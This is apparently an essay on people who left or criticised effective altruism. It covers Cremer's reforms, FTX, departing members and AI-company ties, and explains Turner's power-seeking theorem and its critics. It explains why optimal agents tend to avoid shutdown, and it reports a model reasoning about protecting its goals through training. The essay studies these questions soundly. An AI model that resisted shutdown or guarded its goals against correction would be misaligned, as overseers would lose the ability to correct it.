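Cremer announced the paper on the EA Forum in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She wrote that this was version 28 and that more than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of whom she and Kemp had sought out because they expected them to disagree. Many had been generous and improved the argument, but others accused the two of bad intentions. Some senior scholars told them in private that criticising central figures could cost them and their institutes EA money, and tried to stop publication. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether the fear about funding was justified. They also said they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors".

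Funders replied quickly. MacAskill wrote that he was pained to hear what they had gone through, apologised, and offered to help pay for serious criticism of EA. A grantmaker said he would not hold it against anyone in his decisions if they raised these points. Someone writing for Open Philanthropy said that whoever had predicted it would be angry did not speak for it.

There is no sign in Cremer's accounts that a funder punished her, and the Future of Humanity Institute was still helping to pay for her doctorate in 2023. But people can fear even well-meaning funders, and the same discussion shows why. Rubi argued that funders have a responsibility to reduce the reach of wrong arguments that would do damage if believed, though Rubi said this was not a comment on Cremer and Kemp. Others objected that funders can't reliably tell bad work from work they disagree with. A critic reading that exchange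 would learn that funders might withhold money because they sincerely thought the criticism was poor. An anonymous commenter said that open disagreement would probably destroy any chance of a job or grant in EA.

### Her reforms and MacAskill's answer

In February 2022 Cremer spent an hour in MacAskill's office in Oxford arguing for changes. She also wrote them up for funders in a draft called *EA Structural Reforms*. Among the measures she felt fairly sure about were these:

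- Legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers at EA organisations.
- A public list of funders on every institution's website, and detailed reports of conflicts of interest in grant-making.
- A cut of half in each institution's reliance on EA money within five years, so that it would have to convince outsiders that its work was good.
- Collective decisions on grants within five years, starting with small sums in a safe area. Meanwhile, randomly chosen members would review one existing committee's decisions.
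- No more admiring on-stage interviews with leaders at conferences, and more debates with outside critics.

She was less sure about a "counter foundation" that would investigate EA and other philanthropy, but thought it deserved a proper study.

MacAskill told her that leaders held quite varied opinions. He wanted to support critical work, and the movement later ran a prize contest for criticism. She came away thinking that he found EA's current system for raising and distributing money rigorous enough. He disputes this, and told Kinstler he favoured "increasing donor diversity". Cremer says she was "entirely unsuccessful".

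Part of the difficulty is legal. A forum commenter asked who "we" would be and how anyone would break up the big funding bodies, since most of them are private foundations. Members can vote on how a donor's money is granted only if the donor allows it. Whistleblower protection and conflict-of-interest reports don't face this obstacle and would have been fairly easy to introduce, so the lack of action on them is harder to defend.

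Cremer believes her reforms would probably have reduced EA's exposure to Bankman-Fried. Some would have taken too long, because FTX collapsed nine months after the meeting and her plan to wean institutions off EA money ran for five years. A whistleblower scheme could have been in place before the collapse, but it would have helped only if someone who knew of the fraud had used it. Cremer herself notes that the energy company Enron reported its conflicts of interest thoroughly and still got around the rules.

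### A critic more than a penitent

Cremer does not say in these writings that she regrets her involvement, which included pledging, campaigning and working in Oxford. She criticised the movement while she was part of it and continued after she left. She told Kinstler that the paper with Kemp was her "parting gift" and that MacAskill had been "a bit of my last hope". In her Vox essay she is glad that she turned down Alameda and "furious" at how EA steered students towards risky choices, but her anger is at other people's conduct.

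Cremer plays down her involvement. She writes that she always refused to call herself an effective altruist and had only "a few months of a love affair" with the idea. Kinstler writes that Cremer had stopped using the label by July 2020, which implies that she once used it. Whichever account is right, the pledge, the Stern profile and the job at Bostrom's institute show that she had a substantial role.

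Cremer argues that EA encouraged people to take large risks on behalf of others and would not build institutions in which they "could be wrong safely". She does not think the root of the FTX disaster was longtermism or utilitarianism, the ideas most critics blame.

### The fall of FTX

Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT when MacAskill met him and encouraged him to earn to give. He founded Alameda and then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and pledged to give away most of a fortune that Forbes at one point put at more than $26 billion. MacAskill advised the FTX Future Fund, which directed over $130 million to longtermist and related projects in 2022. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, when it emerged that the exchange had lent billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge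 sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The Future Fund's team, including MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, resigned together. They said they were "shocked and immensely saddened" and condemned any deception by FTX's leaders, but this was sorrow over other people's conduct. MacAskill went further on Twitter the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. He wrote that FTX had enjoyed goodwill partly because of ideas he had spent his career promoting, and added, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." He regretted the effect his ideas might have had but did not withdraw them. His regret was conditional on there having been fraud, which a jury later found.

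People still disagree about whether anyone in EA should have seen the FTX fraud coming. Commenting on the link Griffes posted, Jan Kulveit pointed out that investors such as Sequoia Capital and SoftBank had billions at stake and expert staff, and missed the fraud too. Griffes replied that those investors were rushing to close deals in a hot market, while prominent effective altruists had mentored Bankman-Fried for years. Kulveit is surely right about the typical grant recipient, who had no means of auditing an exchange. Griffes has the better case about the few leaders who knew Bankman-Fried well, because they were unusually well placed to judge his character, even without special access to the accounts.

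### Private doubts become public

Kinstler's article appeared four days after FTX's bankruptcy, but she had been hearing from disenchanted members for two years. Many did not want to be named because they feared losing grants or jobs. A spokesman for the Centre for Effective Altruism denied that the community would retaliate. Cremer had received about a dozen private messages after her paper, including one from a member who thanked her and admitted to being "too cowardly" to comment publicly.

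Ben Chugg was one member who did speak under his own name before the collapse. He was a mathematics student who had come to Oxford because he cared about global poverty. In an influential 2019 paper on strong longtermism, MacAskill and a co-author estimated how many people might live in the future. In the 2021 version, they cut the estimate by several orders of magnitude and kept the conclusion. Chugg decided that such figures had always been arbitrary. He told Kinstler that people were pulling "numbers out of hats" and comparing them with saving children from malaria. He has drifted away from the movement but still donates to and volunteers with parts of it.

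After FTX collapsed, people like this could point to a story their friends and families already knew. Members who had never met Bankman-Fried had to explain him to the people around them, and keeping quiet no longer protected the movement's reputation. Sympathetic outlets also turned critical. Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) called for much stronger safeguards while arguing that EA had saved lives and deserved to continue. The section of Vox that published it disclosed a $200,000 grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation.

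Over four days in early February 2023, EA Forum members posted complaints about sexual harassment (459 comments), a questionable grant, the make-up of a governing board and the movement's "epistemic health". The collapse of FTX had made such doubts public, but many doubters were still unwilling to sign their names, and several of these writers used pseudonyms such as BurnerAcct, whistleblower9 and ConcernedEAs.

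### Three ordinary members

On 5 February 2023, a user called disgruntled_ea published a short post, *I No Longer Feel Comfortable in EA* (2023). The writer had come to EA through a book by Peter Singer and was running a university group. In 2024 another member announced on the forum that they were leaving, and described growing apart from a community that had once excited them. *An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024) appeared on mathbabe, the blog of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The interviewee, "E", had started a student chapter of One for the World, a charity that asks students to pledge 1% of their future income, and then worked for the charity for almost two years.

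The fraud matters less in these accounts than one might expect. It bothers disgruntled_ea most, who finds it embarrassing and resents having to answer for "a man who defrauded millions of people" and for the purchase of castles. E says One for the World deliberately stopped mentioning its link to EA, partly because of Bankman-Fried. The member who left in 2024 doesn't mention him.

All three object to the movement's turn towards AI and the far future. The 2024 leaver saw attention move from concrete projects to research on how possible technologies might affect hypothetical beings, and thought a movement that puts recruitment and fundraising above results could become "an intellectual pyramid scheme". E, who admits knowing little about AI safety, thinks longtermism lets people treat an enjoyable philosophical hobby as a job. And disgruntled_ea objects to the arithmetic of enormous numbers,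 and to being told to spend a life cutting extinction risk by 0.00001% for the sake of 10^18 future people.

In the sharpest reply to *I No Longer Feel Comfortable in EA*, a commenter objected to the complaint that money was being "redirected" from the Global South to AI researchers. The commenter wrote that no cause owns the money, and that by the same logic a supporter of cash transfers could accuse GiveWell of taking from poor villagers to buy malaria nets. The author answered that big funders such as Open Philanthropy do divide one pool between the causes, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Another reader said that AI researchers don't rely on tiny probabilities, because they think catastrophe is likely. This misses part of the objection, because one donor's effect on the danger may be tiny even if the danger is large.

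Another reply was that global health was still EA's best-funded cause and had never received more. Kinstler also reported that it was the largest cause, but said its share was shrinking. EA could therefore be helping more poor people than ever even as its leaders' interest moved elsewhere. One commenter explained why this gives someone who doubts the case for AI safety a practical reason to leave. Much of the money they attract by promoting EA goes to work they think is useless, whereas all the money they attract to a malaria charity goes to malaria.

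Readers of the 2024 farewell post offered gentler advice. An Open Philanthropy employee suggested following good charities on social media and filtering AI posts out of the forum. A community organiser, who often heard the same complaint from members, replied that a better news feed would not change which projects get funded or whom 80,000 Hours chooses to coach. Another reader downvoted the post because it repeated familiar conclusions without giving evidence. That criticism is fair, since the post names no project, grant or person.

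The three accounts differ most on the social scene. The 2024 leaver says only that questionable people were exploiting the community's openness to put forward their views. In the first version of the post, disgruntled_ea complained of being associated with "predatory polyamorous rationalists", which several readers took as an attack on everyone with more than one partner. One compared it to writing "predatory gays". The author removed the word "polyamorous" the next day, but cited TIME's report on sexual misconduct and said newcomers should not feel pressured into a way of life. A gay commenter disliked the author's language but thought polyamorous culture in the San Francisco Bay Area had probably contributed to the problem.

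E describes men at large EA conferences who tried to talk people into threesomes and made women uncomfortable. E also describes senior figures who had young assistants collect their laundry, because an hour of the senior person's time was supposedly better spent on AI. E doesn't say whether these are first-hand observations. Some of the interview is also imprecise. E guesses that EA is at least 80% straight white men, but in the 2024 EA Survey even the share of all men was lower than that.

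E is more reliable on the work itself. One for the World's students often cancelled their pledges a year or two after graduating, when they earned less than they had hoped or saw the money leave their accounts. Other campus groups recruited fewer people but persuaded them so thoroughly that they reorganised their careers around EA. E found the methods for attracting 19-year-olds "terrifying" and spoke of brainwashing. But One for the World's gentler approach was losing donors because it required so little belief.

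None of the three says they wish they had never joined. E still admires GiveWell, and the 2024 leaver planned to keep donating without the label. The author who felt ashamed to be called an effective altruist was about to sign the Giving What We Can pledge.

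## Alex Turner and others who rejected the arguments for AI risk

Members who left after the FTX scandal mostly complained about the movement's money, priorities and social life. Few of them had studied the argument that an AI might seize power. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, had worked on that argument for years, and other people cited a theorem he had proved as mathematical support for it. In 2023 he warned readers that his explanation of the theorem was practically irrelevant to making AI safe. Two contributors to the EA Forum rejected much more of the case for AI risk. One had feared AI for about ten years before the work of the physicist David Deutsch changed their mind. The other, Yarrow Bouchard, thinks AGI is too far off for today's safety research to be useful.

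### The power-seeking theorem

A machine built to make paperclips and one built to make people look happy will both do better if they stay switched on and acquire more computers. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AIs might therefore seek power whatever their goals. Turner wanted to prove it mathematically, and wrote a paper with Smith and other colleagues for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) showed that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, the agent does best under most possible goals by keeping its options open.

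The proof concerns a simplified world called a Markov decision process. The world has a finite number of states, such as the possible screens in a game of Pac-Man. In each state the agent chooses an action, and what happens next depends only on that state and that action. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time, where later rewards may count for less than earlier ones.

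Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down and going to a junction. Shutdown is an end state, where the agent stays forever. The junction leads to three other end states, and the agent can pick any of them. If the agent is patient enough, rewards along the way hardly matter, so it should head for the end state with the highest reward. If the four end-state rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best. Shutdown is therefore best in a quarter of cases, and avoiding it is optimal in the other three quarters, even though nobody gave the agent a goal of surviving. With 99 end states beyond the junction, shutdown would be best in only one case in a hundred.

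An agent that maximizes only the reward from its next step has no such tendency. It compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing at the junction, and either is equally likely to be higher.

Independent draws are a strong assumption, and the 2021 proof replaces them with a symmetry. Suppose the rewards are 9 for shutdown, 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The agent should shut down, but if you swap the 9 with any other number, it shouldn't. Any four different numbers can be arranged on the four states in 24 ways, and six of these put the largest number on shutdown while 18 put it somewhere else. The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after the other, then at least as many arrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other.

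Turner also defined power, as the reward an agent can expect from a given state, averaged over many possible goals, if it acts optimally. In symbols,

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's patience, V* is the total reward under the best policy, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a patient agent has a power of 1/2 at shutdown, where it has no choice. At the junction it has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three such draws.

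An action that gives an agent more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), the longer online version of the paper, has an appendix on cases where seeking power is a detour. In another of Turner's examples, where rewards tend to be high and the agent is very impatient, walking straight into a dead end is optimal about 91% of the time. In the paper, Turner and his coauthors also cautioned that trained systems are rarely optimal and that they had not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjectured that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

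### Turner's notice

Despite these cautions, people used the paper to persuade others. One researcher told Turner that they often referred specialists at DeepMind to it, because a formal conference paper was a much better reference for that audience than Omohundro's paper.

On 16 May 2023, Turner put a notice at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his plain-language explanation of the theorem. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do. He expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed his later essay, "Reward is not the optimization target".

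The theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In actual reinforcement learning, a neural network acts and a program scores the action. A training algorithm then uses the score to adjust the numbers inside the network, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This process doesn't require the network to have a high score as its goal. Turner compares reward to a dial that sets how strongly each example changes the network, and to a chisel that carves circuits into it.

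If a network earns a point each time it reaches a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the maze, training might produce a network that looks for coins, one that always heads right, or one with some habit that nobody has named. All of them would earn every point in training, but they would behave differently if somebody moved the coin.

The figure of three quarters therefore applies to perfect maximisers of reward. To estimate how often trained networks would resist shutdown, researchers would need to know what goals, if any, training tends to produce, which the theorem does not show. Turner's objection undermines a proof of the danger but does not rule out the danger, because a network that had learned to pursue an ambitious goal might still have a reason to avoid shutdown.

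### What he kept

Turner had a higher opinion of a sequel he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli for the same conference in 2022. It drops the assumption that agents are optimal and relies on "retargetability", meaning that changing a setting can direct the same decision process toward different outcomes. In the shutdown example, an agent that seeks the lowest reward also avoids shutdown in three quarters of cases, because the lowest of the four rewards is equally likely to fall on any outcome. The result also covers agents that sample a few plans at random and choose the best.

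Turner wrote that this version "actually has a shot" at applying to realistic training. He and Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an AI, and that most of these goals would lead it to seek power. But Turner was reluctant to publicise the paper because he had come to think the usual worries about "utility maximization" were subtly misguided. Whenever he imagined posting the result, he felt that sharing it would "just make it worse".

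Turner remains proud of the first paper, which he considers well written within its scope, and he has added disclaimers to it. The researcher who had recommended the paper at DeepMind asked why Turner wished he had stopped working on the subject sooner. Turner did not dispute that he wished this. He answered that the research was "more useful than nothing", but that he couldn't picture anybody looking back and saying alignment might have failed without it. The researcher could, because engineers might use the theory to build systems that have no incentive to seek power.

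Turner's regret is narrow and concerns an idea. He stands by the mathematics but regrets the picture of AI that it gave readers. Rationalists admire people for admitting mistakes, so a notice like his probably does little harm to its author's reputation among them. But it was unusual for an author to tell people that his best-known argument might make them worse at their work.

### Critics of the theorem

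In 2021, two years before the notice, a reader urged caution about the paper after spending more than 40 hours reading and discussing its successive versions. The reader counted about 19 non-trivial definitions, could find no simple description of the environments the main claim covered, and thought nobody should cite the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI.

One of the reader's examples was a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. The theorem applies only when sets of options match exactly. A player who gets eaten is certain to end up at the "game over" screen, but because the ghost moves at random, no strategy for a living player leads with certainty to any one final screen. The options therefore don't match and the proof doesn't apply, even though staying alive is plainly useful.

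Turner strongly disagreed with nearly all of this criticism. He said that he had hedged his claims more carefully than most work he could recall, and that he could almost always use his theorems to reason about a new environment. The paper did include the caveats, though the reader had a point that its title gave a stronger impression. The reader had doubted that the theorem covered enough environments. Turner eventually judged the work more harshly, because he came to doubt that reward functions describe what trained systems want.

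The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that even if AIs did pursue their rewards, Turner's theorem would not support the fear of catastrophe. The theorem shows only that keeping options open is usually best. To support that fear, it would have to show that AIs are likely to pursue power so single-mindedly that they permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

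Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions as though an AI might end up with any of them, because engineers choose rewards deliberately. If a person could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her, most rearrangements of a perfectly moral set of values would rank one of the three bad options highest, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to choose one of those. A defender of the theorem could reply that nobody yet knows how to make an AI moderately decent. Thorstad accepts that this may be true, but says it needs an argument separate from the theorem.

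His cleverest objection imagines that an agent, instead of shutting down, can enter "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where it counts sheep forever. If ten such states replace shutdown in the earlier example, and the junction still leads to three, the best end state lies in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13, so by the theorem's reasoning most agents would choose to enter Dreamland.

A defender could say that a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as one because they are much the same. But that means giving up counting states, which is also what made shutdown look unattractive. If the defender accepts the result instead, engineers can make AI safer by offering it a Dreamland. Nobody seriously expects that to work, so the first answer is better. The result therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

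Turner had found something similar. In his theorems, agents have a strong tendency to survive if their goals concern what they observe, but the tendency disappears if goals can also concern the exact sequence of actions. Optimal behaviour then looks like "random twitching".

### Turner's later views

An undated Future of Life Institute profile, which lists Alex Turner at Google DeepMind, quotes him as thinking that AI "will go very wrong by default". By September 2024 he no longer felt "that doomy" about the technical problem of aligning AGI, and he attributed most of the remaining danger to misuse.

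In 2026 Turner acted on that second worry. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes his months of lobbying inside the company against letting the American military use its AI without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google signed a deal that, by his account, made no binding concessions to employees with ethical concerns. He left on 9 June. He also accused the company of abandoning its earlier promises about weapons. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles" after the company changed its published principles in 2025.

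An AI that does exactly what a government tells it to poses a different kind of danger from one that resists shutdown. Turner concluded that society can't rely on well-meaning people to stand firm, and called for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. He remains in the field and the community. He now works independently on alignment, and his longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, begins with his "most cherished memories of the Rationalist community".

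### A believer persuaded by David Deutsch

The EA Forum contributor who read Deutsch gave up nearly the whole outlook. They had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out, had accepted the movement's picture of AI "almost by default", and for about a decade considered AI the greatest threat to humanity. Deutsch's books persuaded them that this picture rested on a mistaken philosophy of knowledge. They later found the same objections set out clearly in Brett Hall's long critique of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress.

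Deutsch sees a person as a "universal explainer", able to create explanations that no past data contained. Darwin, for example, did not calculate the theory of evolution from measurements of beaks. The contributor argues that language models only remix their training data, so making them bigger will not turn them into minds. A real AGI would require a philosophical breakthrough in understanding how people come up with explanations.

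The contributor also borrows an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. Future technology depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, and anyone who could predict those ideas would already have them, so forecasts of technological progress are a kind of prophecy. This is a good argument against predicting the content of a discovery, but a much weaker one against predicting that a discovery will happen. You can be confident that a grandmaster will beat you at chess without knowing the moves, and a company can expect its next model to be better without knowing what it will write. The argument also weakens the contributor's own promise that AI will bring no catastrophe and no long-term unemployment, because someone who thinks the growth of knowledge is unpredictable has little basis for making it.

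Their last argument is moral. They say that a true AGI would be a person with rights, and that locking it up would be the surest way to make it an enemy. They think it would probably also surpass us morally, because moral progress comes from better explanations. Yudkowsky believed something similar when he was young, and giving up that belief turned him into a campaigner. Thorstad is more careful, and cites evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, but treats whether a machine would act on them as a separate question.

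The contributor says the old belief was wrong, but does not say they regret having held it. They apologised for suggesting in the post that people who call for regulation have cynical motives, and withdrew the suggestion because they had once sincerely held such views themselves. One reader noticed that a language model had helped write the post, which the contributor cheerfully admitted.

### Yarrow Bouchard's odds

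Bouchard became interested in EA before it had a name and later helped run a university group. She has written that EA was once "something I loved" and that she now strongly opposes the rationalists' influence on it. She doesn't say in her posts on AGI that she promoted the fear of AI. She has lost faith in a movement that took up a belief she rejects, rather than come to regret a belief of her own.

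Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, defined AGI strictly, as a system that matches people at learning from few examples, working reliably, adapting to new problems and producing original ideas. She put the chance of such a system within seven years at well under 1 in 1,000. She argued that language models do well on benchmarks because people design those tests to be easy to grade and within the models' reach. The models did less well on real work. In one study, programmers who used an AI assistant were 19% less productive.

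Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, also calculated that people learn the video game StarCraft II more than 2,500 times faster than DeepMind's AlphaStar. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of games against itself to reach the top league, while a human professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had about 23 years of practice. She thought extra computing power could not make up the difference, and cited an estimate by Toby Ord that repeating the growth in reinforcement learning for language models so far would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

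Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, replied by asking Bouchard to imagine hearing in 2018 that an approach known from a paper or two would, within seven years, pass PhD-level exams in every field and solve new International Mathematical Olympiad problems. He wrote that she would have called this extremely unlikely, and yet it happened. Byrnes also doubts that language models lead to AGI, but he wanted her to allow for much more uncertainty about whatever replaces them. Bouchard answered that a lot of progress in seven years is not necessarily enough progress. Another commenter, under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, responded to a survey in which 76% of experts thought current methods were unlikely to produce AGI. The commenter argued that many of those experts could still believe there was a 10% chance, which would be plenty to justify working on the problem.

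Bouchard has since become more certain. She now puts the chance of AGI in the next decade at "much less than 0.01%", and expects the money spent on AGI safety to be wasted. She compares the spending to paying philosophers in the 1920s to think about social media addiction. A number that low is very hard to justify. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that she misunderstands how AI systems learn, and a 1 in 10 chance of AGI within the decade if she does. Those two figures alone put the chance of AGI at 1 in 1,000, more than ten times her estimate.

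### AI progress and self-protective reasoning in 2026

Language models have produced several correct and novel ideas since November 2025, when Bouchard asked why they had never produced one in any scientific or academic field. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao (July 2026) judged in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In October an OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction (*The Mathocalypse*).

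These results also count against the claim that language models can only remix. A follower of Deutsch could answer that people had posed both problems, and that a proof is not a theory of the world like Darwin's. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves a much narrower claim than the original.

Bouchard had also suggested giving a model a video game it had never seen. ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, is close to what he described. The best models scored under 1% when it appeared in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard version.

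Bouchard's skepticism about AI is better supported when it concerns ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) tried six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Bouchard has written that GPT-6 Astra seemed no better than its predecessors at the web searches she uses it for. She allowed that language models help with mathematics research but found it hard to imagine that such research matters economically. That may be true, but it doesn't answer her earlier question of whether the models could have new ideas at all.

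This progress does not make Turner's theorem apply, because a more capable network still does not perfectly maximise its reward. Evidence about what trained models do bears more directly on his doubts. Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its conduct during training will affect later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted.

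Thorstad cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that makes such behaviour less surprising. Gallow finds that even if you assume very little about an AI's designers, you can expect the AI to favour preserving its options, preserving its present goals and leaving less to chance. Occasional reasoning of this kind in one model is far from a bid for power, and guarding the developers' goals might be welcome. But Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, and Turner's objection does not remove that concern, because this behaviour comes from an actual trained network.

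## Members who left over the movement's ties to AI companies

Turner quit Google DeepMind over a military contract but stayed in the movement. Other members left because they think AI could be catastrophic and that their friends are helping to build it. Two of them, a donor who posts as sapphire and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, say they share the blame.

### "Saying Goodbye"

*Saying Goodbye* (sapphire, 2025), posted on LessWrong on 3 August 2025 and also on the EA Forum, is the angrier farewell. Sapphire had given the movement a good deal. By their own account, they made money from cryptocurrency in 2017 and 2021 and both times gave away half of it before tax, although they often had no job and their partner was in very poor health.

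In the essay, sapphire argues that the American government has more or less decided that whoever reaches AGI first will control the future, so it has cut China off from advanced chips and hopes to win before Chinese factories catch up. The essay blames *AI 2027* and similar efforts for encouraging "this madness". It argues that China can accept American dominance or try to win, and that if China wins, it will have little reason to be kind. Instead, sapphire would prefer a slower pace and international institutions with enough authority to guarantee everyone a share of the benefits.

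The essay describes a "breakneck race we started", and an earlier comment in *All of sapphire's Comments + Replies* suggests what "we" meant. The author spent a day crying after reading a congressional report that they thought would start an arms race, and asked, "How could we have done something so terrible". They partly blamed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had widely promoted a report called *Situational Awareness*, and added that the "background work" predated his involvement.

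One reader, akash, asked what that background work was, and whether the movement had made Aschenbrenner write what he did. As far as akash could tell, most members opposed starting a war between great powers. Michael Dickens was also saddened by the congressional report but did not feel he had contributed to it. Another commenter, wolframhead, was closer to sapphire's view and thought EA might have done more harm than good overall because of its effect on the speed of AI development. Whether the early warnings sped up the race is a separate and older dispute. On China, akash has the stronger argument, because sapphire names one author with ties to the movement and no policy that the movement as a whole supported.

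The essay's second charge is greed. It says that Anthropic hired "a ton of rationalists and EAs", and that even people working in AI safety have made tens of millions of dollars. Its author went to LessOnline and Manifest, two gatherings popular with rationalists, in a last attempt to stay in the movement. Most people there supposedly admitted, when pressed a little, that they wanted money and power. The author later met a woman on a dating app who hoped to work at Anthropic. She thought AI was dangerous and would worsen inequality, but wanted to secure her "slice of the lightcone", meaning a share of the reachable universe, before it was too late.

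That story is memorable, but it is about one person, and the essay doesn't name any of the hedge funds or promoters of worthless cryptocurrencies it accuses. The author had earlier enjoyed the same gatherings and once described talking to people there as "super fun and easy".

Donations are an easier way to check how altruistic members are. In an older discussion, sapphire claimed that people who had pledged a tenth of their income did not give that much, on average, until they earned about $1 million a year. Jeff Kaufman looked at the chart behind the claim, which seemed to come from the 2020 EA Survey, and thought the line crossed 10% just below $300,000. He also suspected a problem with the curve fit. Even on Kaufman's reading, many people with good salaries were giving less than they had promised, though this applies to EA in general and not specifically to employees of AI companies.

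The third charge is that AI systems may be suffering. The essay opens with a speech by AM, the computer in a Harlan Ellison story that hates the humans who made it. Its author writes that RLHF, which trains a model on people's preferences among its answers, made that hatred easier to imagine. On this account, a model wants to respond one way, its training stops it, and it usually can't explain the restriction. AI companions trouble the author more, because companies design them to seem to have feelings. A companion that did have feelings would have no body, property or rights, its world would consist of one customer, and somebody could edit its memory or delete it.

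The author concedes that there may be "nothing behind the curtain" but isn't sure enough to act on that. The evidence that models feel anything is weak, since a model trained on human writing can produce convincing expressions of panic either way. But uncertainty is enough to support the argument if treating the models more gently requires little sacrifice. Torres, by contrast, fears that people at AI companies will take the welfare of models so seriously that they put human needs second.

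This essay's author clearly regrets their involvement, writing that they "had to face the fact that I'd wasted years of my life". They have left every group chat with too many effective altruists or rationalists in it and ended many friendships, and they report that their hands have stopped shaking. Most of the regret is about the community, but the repeated "we" also conveys some regret about the movement's effects. The author still credits Yudkowsky and a few others with resisting temptation.

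A commenter on the EA Forum replied that most effective altruists do not work on AI but on global health, animal welfare, nuclear war or pandemics, mostly for low salaries, and that they generally have no interest in living forever. The commenter was also puzzled that anyone would respond to AI by chasing money, since a world of abundance should make money matter less and friendship more.

The reply is fair to thousands of people whom the essay insults in passing. But sapphire had already answered part of it in an earlier comment on EA's growing emphasis on AI. They wrote that money does go to other causes, but the most influential members have always concentrated on AI, and editions of the EA handbook introduced other causes largely to argue for AI instead. Sarah Cheng of the Centre for Effective Altruism disagreed. She said that when she taught the introductory course with the previous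 handbook, AI hardly came up until the week on longtermism, and that animal welfare seemed more common than AI safety in a post about where the centre's staff were donating.

### Oliver Habryka leaves the EA Forum

Habryka had much more influence over the movement than sapphire, and he had doubts for longer before he left. His organisation, Lightcone, maintains LessWrong. In August 2021 it opened offices in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, which cost about $70,000 a month in rent and $35,000 in food and drink. About 500 to 600 people used them. He and his colleague Ben Pace closed the offices in March 2023. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) reproduces the messages in which they explained the decision to the people who worked there.

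Habryka wrote that the offices made sense only if the movement was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted this before FTX collapsed, and the collapse made his doubts much stronger. He now thought that helping the movement grow was too likely to do harm to justify the effort.

The messages include a list that he had written in October 2022, a month before FTX's bankruptcy. It describes several ways in which good intentions could make AI more dangerous:

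- RLHF makes a badly aligned system look well behaved, so people take the problem less seriously, and it produces saleable products that attract more investment.
- Talking about the danger of AGI had mostly made people excited about AGI, and few of them had slowed down.
- A lot of alignment research looked "suspiciously indistinguishable" from research that simply makes AI more capable. He suspected that people liked being able to present the same work as both.

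By January 2023 Habryka thought the movement's ideas had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he would feel better about a world without any of them, though he was quite uncertain. He also worried about Anthropic's plan, which, as he understood it, was to do cutting-edge research to gain influence and then behave more carefully than its rivals. That could work if its leaders were trustworthy, but he felt only slightly better able to judge their character than he had been to judge that of FTX's leaders. If they weren't trustworthy, Anthropic was just another competitor in the race.

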